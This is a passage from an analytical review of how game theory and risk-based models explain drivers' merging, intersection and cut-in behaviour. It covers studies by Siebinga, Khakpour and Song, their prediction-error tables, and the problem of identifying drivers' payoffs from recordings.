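In the researchers' statistical model, each extra metre by which a driver was on course to be ahead at the merge point roughly tripled the odds of going first. But driving 0.8 m/s faster reduced those odds as much as losing 2.4 metres of that lead, probably because a faster car due at the merge point at the same time as the other car starts further back, and participants tended to let the car in front go first.

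Conflicts took the longest to resolve when the cars started level at the same speed, and the least time when the speeds were equal but one driver had a head start.

Participants held a pedal at one level and then abruptly changed to another, so graphs of their speed consist of straight lines with sharp corners. Many acted as soon as they gained control. In most trials without a collision, the driver who eventually went first began by accelerating and the other began by braking, so they had apparently settled on compatible plans while still in the tunnel.

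This is good evidence that positions and speeds help drivers select an equilibrium, but coordinating was easier in the experiment than it is on a road. Participants saw the vehicles from above, which made distances easy to judge. Most pairs already knew each other, and each pair met 110 times. The researchers found no sign of learning after the practice trials, but strangers merging from a ramp have only one attempt, with no practice together beforehand.

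### The case against payoff maximisers

Siebinga and colleagues argue that these results count against two common kinds of model, one of which treats the merge as a single decision that depends on each driver's payoffs. Because the starting positions and speeds usually determined who went first, differences in individual payoffs would improve predictions only when the drivers started closely matched.

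In the other kind of model, drivers continuously adjust their acceleration to maximise a payoff. Many of these models penalise the squared difference between actual and desired speed, which makes speed follow a smooth curve over time. The participants' speed plots had straight lines and corners, which don't fit that assumption.

In an earlier paper, *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) objected that game theory also leaves out communication. In a standard game, drivers predict each other's actions from payoffs they are assumed to know, and a car's position and speed only describe the current situation. On real roads, people also use position and speed to judge what the other driver intends.

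Their alternative works as follows:

1. Each driver plans a path for the next few seconds that stays close to the desired speed without much acceleration.
2. Each driver watches the other car and forms a probability distribution over its future positions.
3. From the plan and this belief, each driver estimates the probability of a collision.
4. If that risk rises above the driver's upper threshold, the driver looks for a safer plan, starting with a small change to the old one.
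5. If the risk stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver makes a new plan to return to normal speed.

Each driver in this model predicts where the other car is going without inferring what its driver wants. Drivers make a new plan when they estimate that the risk is above their upper threshold, which is higher for aggressive drivers. If one driver's upper threshold is 0.4 and the other's is 0.6, and both estimate the risk at 0.45, only the first makes a new plan. If that driver brakes, the risk falls for both, and the second may never have to act.

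When the drivers are closely matched, a small change in one driver's threshold can reverse who goes first. In one simulation, the driver whose upper threshold was smaller braked and went second. When the researchers raised that driver's lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, the driver accelerated and went first. The driver changed strategy because one attempt to find a safer plan had failed.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, then fitted a revised version to the simulator experiment, with separate risk thresholds for each of the 18 participants. The model reproduced the angular shape of the drivers' speed curves and, for most pairs, how much each driver did to avoid a collision. It produced 29 collisions in 990 simulated trials, and its average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5 metres for the participants.

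However, the model underestimated how much speed differences affected who went first, and it predicted the gaps of individual pairs poorly. It also occasionally brought a car to a complete stop, which the participants never did.

The model reproduces an impressive range of behaviour, but Siebinga and colleagues fitted and evaluated it on the same trials and set ten further parameters by hand. They also didn't run a game-theoretic model on those trials, so the results show that communication and perceived risk can account for the behaviour, but not that they do so better than payoffs.

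### How a game theorist could reply

Steady pedal positions rule out some payoff functions, but drivers who hold the pedal still could be maximising a different one. If planning takes effort, it can be best to keep the pedal still until the situation has changed enough to make a new plan worthwhile. A game in which drivers choose one acceleration and keep it for a second or two would produce the same straight lines and corners in a plot of speed against time.

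Game theory can also include communication. In a Bayesian game, a driver can learn about the other driver's type from how the car moves, and several of the automated planners described earlier do this. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that some models estimate part of the other driver's payoff during the encounter, but object that these models assume the rest is known and don't treat movement as intentional communication. This criticism is fair for most published driving games, but it doesn't apply to game theory in general.

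Both approaches also treat drivers as optimisers. Drivers in the risk model choose the plan with the lowest combined penalty for accelerating and for departing from their desired speed, subject to a limit on perceived risk. However, they optimise only occasionally, and they plan around a forecast of what the other driver will do instead of assuming that the other driver is also optimising.

The instructions also limit what the experiment can show about payoffs. Participants wanted to keep their speed, so each did best if the other made the whole adjustment, whether by speeding up or slowing down. They had no reason to want to go first, unlike the drivers in the running example.

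In *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) tested a driver model with payoffs learned by inverse reinforcement learning, the kind of model that automated cars use to predict what people will do. The model generalised poorly to recordings of real traffic on German motorways, although controllers using such models had produced safe behaviour in simulation.

### Four intersections in Washington, D.C.

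*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful test of strategic reasoning so far. It models traffic at four intersections as a game between the drivers of up to six vehicles, who choose their steering and acceleration continuously. Each driver tries to minimise a total penalty, which includes penalties for departing from the preferred speed and lane, steering or accelerating hard, following too closely, and predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. The solution is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

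The researchers fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles. They then predicted how 96 other vehicles would move, using the average parameters of the fitted vehicles that made the same movement at the same kind of junction. They compared these predictions with those of other models, including SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with fixed rules for following and giving way, which they calibrated to the same data.

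Two other comparison models were versions of the game with the same cost functions but different assumptions about how drivers respond to each other. In the independent version, each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the other vehicles. In the cooperative version, all drivers minimise their total cost. The table gives the average position error in metres over windows of about eight seconds.

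| Test | Nash game | Independent | Cooperative | SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 held-out vehicles, end location known | 4.33 | 4.41 | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| 96 held-out vehicles, only route known | 7.42 | 7.79 | 7.91 | 11.69 |
| Cross-validation on 819 vehicles, only route known | 7.45 | 7.78 | 7.77 | 11.06 |

For cross-validation, the researchers split the 819 vehicles into ten groups of encounters and predicted each group with parameters from the other nine. The Nash game's prediction error was 3.61 metres lower than SUMO's, and 0.33 and 0.32 metres lower than those of the independent and cooperative versions. On the 96 held-out vehicles, the differences were 4.27, 0.37 and 0.49 metres. All the differences were statistically significant.

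The error depends heavily on what information the model is given. The game's error was only 1.00 metre on the vehicles used for fitting, where each vehicle had its own parameters and the model was given its final position and finishing time. When the model was given the held-out vehicles' final positions but not their finishing times, none of the differences in position error was significant. A low error in fitting, or in a test that reveals the destination, is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict traffic.

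### How much comes from strategic interaction

In the cross-validation, the game beat SUMO by 3.61 metres, and the independent version beat it by 3.28 metres. Anticipating the other drivers' responses therefore accounts for 0.33 metres, or about 9% of the improvement. Most of the gain comes from describing each driver's speed and path better.

Strategic reasoning matters more when another vehicle is close. For the 521 vehicles with a relevant neighbour within 20 metres, the Nash game had an error of 7.62 metres, about 6% lower than the independent version's 8.09 metres. For the other 298 vehicles, the difference was only 0.07 metres. This pattern is good evidence that the effect is real, because the benefit appears where drivers have someone to anticipate.

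Even the 6% may overstate the value of anticipation. The independent driver assumes that other vehicles will head for their destinations as if nobody else were there, and never updates this forecast. A real driver who doesn't think strategically would still notice the other car braking. An independent model that updated its forecast every half second would be harder to outperform.

An average position error may not show how well a model predicts the encounters in which anticipation matters most. Khakpour and colleagues attribute about 90% of the squared error to timing along the path, partly because the recordings don't include the traffic signals. A car waiting at a red light can therefore produce a large error that has nothing to do with another driver. The test most relevant to who goes first covered only eight pairs of vehicles, with their end points known, and the game predicted the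 right order for seven of them.

### Learning the payoffs of a cut-in

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026), a study of discretionary lane changes, shows why the comparison with a non-strategic model matters. The study used highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, to predict cut-ins, which are lane changes into a gap so small that the driver behind may have to brake.

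Song selected situations in which the gap between two vehicles in the next lane was 1.0 to 4.5 seconds and the driver considering the cut-in was travelling at a different speed from the through driver. A situation counted as a cut-in if the driver considering it changed lanes within the next three seconds. Song used about 586,000 samples for fitting and 295,000 for testing, and about 21.5% of the samples were cut-ins.

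The models estimate how much weight drivers give to safety, comfort, efficiency and feasibility, and predict choices with a logit rule. Each of the four versions has more features than the last, such as recent traffic trends or short simulations of what happens next. The benchmark was the quantal response model by Wang, Li and colleagues that had reached over 91.5% accuracy on NGSIM.

Precision in the table is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of real cut-ins that the model predicted. The F1 score combines the two. The first two rows are simple rules calculated from the overall share of cut-ins.

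| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "stay" | 78.5% | none predicted | 0% | 0 |
| Always predict "cut-in" | 21.5% | 21.5% | 100% | 0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% | 0.08 |
| Base | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% | 0.39 |
| Enhanced | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% | 0.33 |
| Advanced | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% | 0.45 |
| Hybrid | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% | 0.09 |

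None of the models was as accurate as always predicting "stay". Song reasonably points out that accuracy is misleading here because the models were tuned to find the rarer cut-ins. The advanced model finds almost half of the cut-ins, and its precision is about twice the overall cut-in rate. But the enhanced model, which has the highest precision, has a lower F1 score than always predicting "cut-in".

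The claim that one learned model was over eleven times as precise as the benchmark is also doubtful. If 21.5% of the situations were cut-ins, the benchmark's recall figures for cut-ins and stays would imply a precision of about 29%, not the reported 4.4%. By the same calculation, the hybrid model's precision would be about 38%, not 5.3%. The learned models may still be better than the benchmark.

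In three of the four models (base, enhanced and advanced), the game also has no effect on the predictions, because cutting in is assumed to be worth the same to the driver whether or not the through driver yields. If that payoff is U and the through driver yields with probability p, the expected payoff is pU + (1 − p)U = U, so the driver doesn't need to anticipate what the through driver will do. The results for these models show that learned features help predict cut-ins, but they don't test strategic reasoning.

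### Different payoffs, same choices

A model that predicts well may still have the wrong payoffs, because several combinations of payoffs and solution concepts can produce the same recorded behaviour. Researchers can't tell from the recordings which combination is correct. This is called the identification problem.

Models with different assumptions about drivers can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose two equally matched drivers in the running example each go 38% of the time. A quantal response equilibrium with a precision of 0.2 fits this if a contested merge has a payoff of −10, and a mixed Nash equilibrium fits it if the payoff is about −3.8. A modeller using the first would conclude that drivers make errors, while one using the second would conclude that they make none but fear a conflict less. In Khakpour and colleagues' data, the Nash, independent and cooperative versions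 also fitted about equally well, with errors between 1.00 and 1.05 metres on the training vehicles.

The payoff for a crash is particularly hard to estimate because crashes are so rare. The two pure equilibria of the running example exist whenever a contested merge is worth less than 1. If drivers always settle on one of them, they will behave the same way whether a contested merge is worth −2 or −1,000. Allowing for driver errors hardly helps. With a precision of 1, a through driver would fail to yield to a car that is certain to merge about once in 60,000 encounters if a contested merge is worth −10, and about once in 1.3 billion if it is worth −20. Most of the datasets used for these models contain hundreds or thousands of encounters.

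Khakpour and colleagues couldn't estimate from the Washington recordings how strongly most drivers avoid crossing traffic, because the vehicles usually stayed 9 to 13 metres apart and the model's conflict term acts mainly within about 3 metres. They therefore simulated 93 much tighter conflicts. The vehicles collided in 43% of them when the conflict term had a weight of 100, and in 12% when it had a weight of 1,000. There were no collisions when the researchers kept the higher weight, raised the penalty on hard steering and made the penalty for contact much stiffer.

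These changes didn't make the predictions of recorded traffic less accurate. A model that crashes in almost half of tight conflicts can therefore predict ordinary recorded traffic about as well as one that never crashes. A lack of information about close conflicts may also explain some of the crashes in the Leeds simulations.

Khakpour and colleagues recommend estimating weights from data where possible and setting the rest to meet safety and comfort targets. This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but a weight chosen to prevent crashes reflects how the researchers want cars to behave and doesn't measure how much people fear a collision.

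Learned payoffs need the same caution. Song limited most weights to between −2 and 2, and several weights in the base model came out at exactly 2. Song interprets the weights as measures of drivers' priorities, but those at 2 might well have been larger if the limit had been 3.

Researchers could distinguish between some of the explanations by changing only one driver's payoff. In the 38% example, if the merging driver's payoff for going first rises from 3 to 5, the mixed Nash equilibrium predicts that this driver will still go 38% of the time, while the quantal response equilibrium predicts about 50%.

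Researchers could test this in a coupled simulator by paying one participant more for going first. On real roads, they could use the remaining length of the ramp in a similar way, because it matters to the merging driver and has little direct effect on the through driver. Neither test would show how much drivers fear a crash, since nobody can get hurt in a simulator and very few real merges end in a collision.
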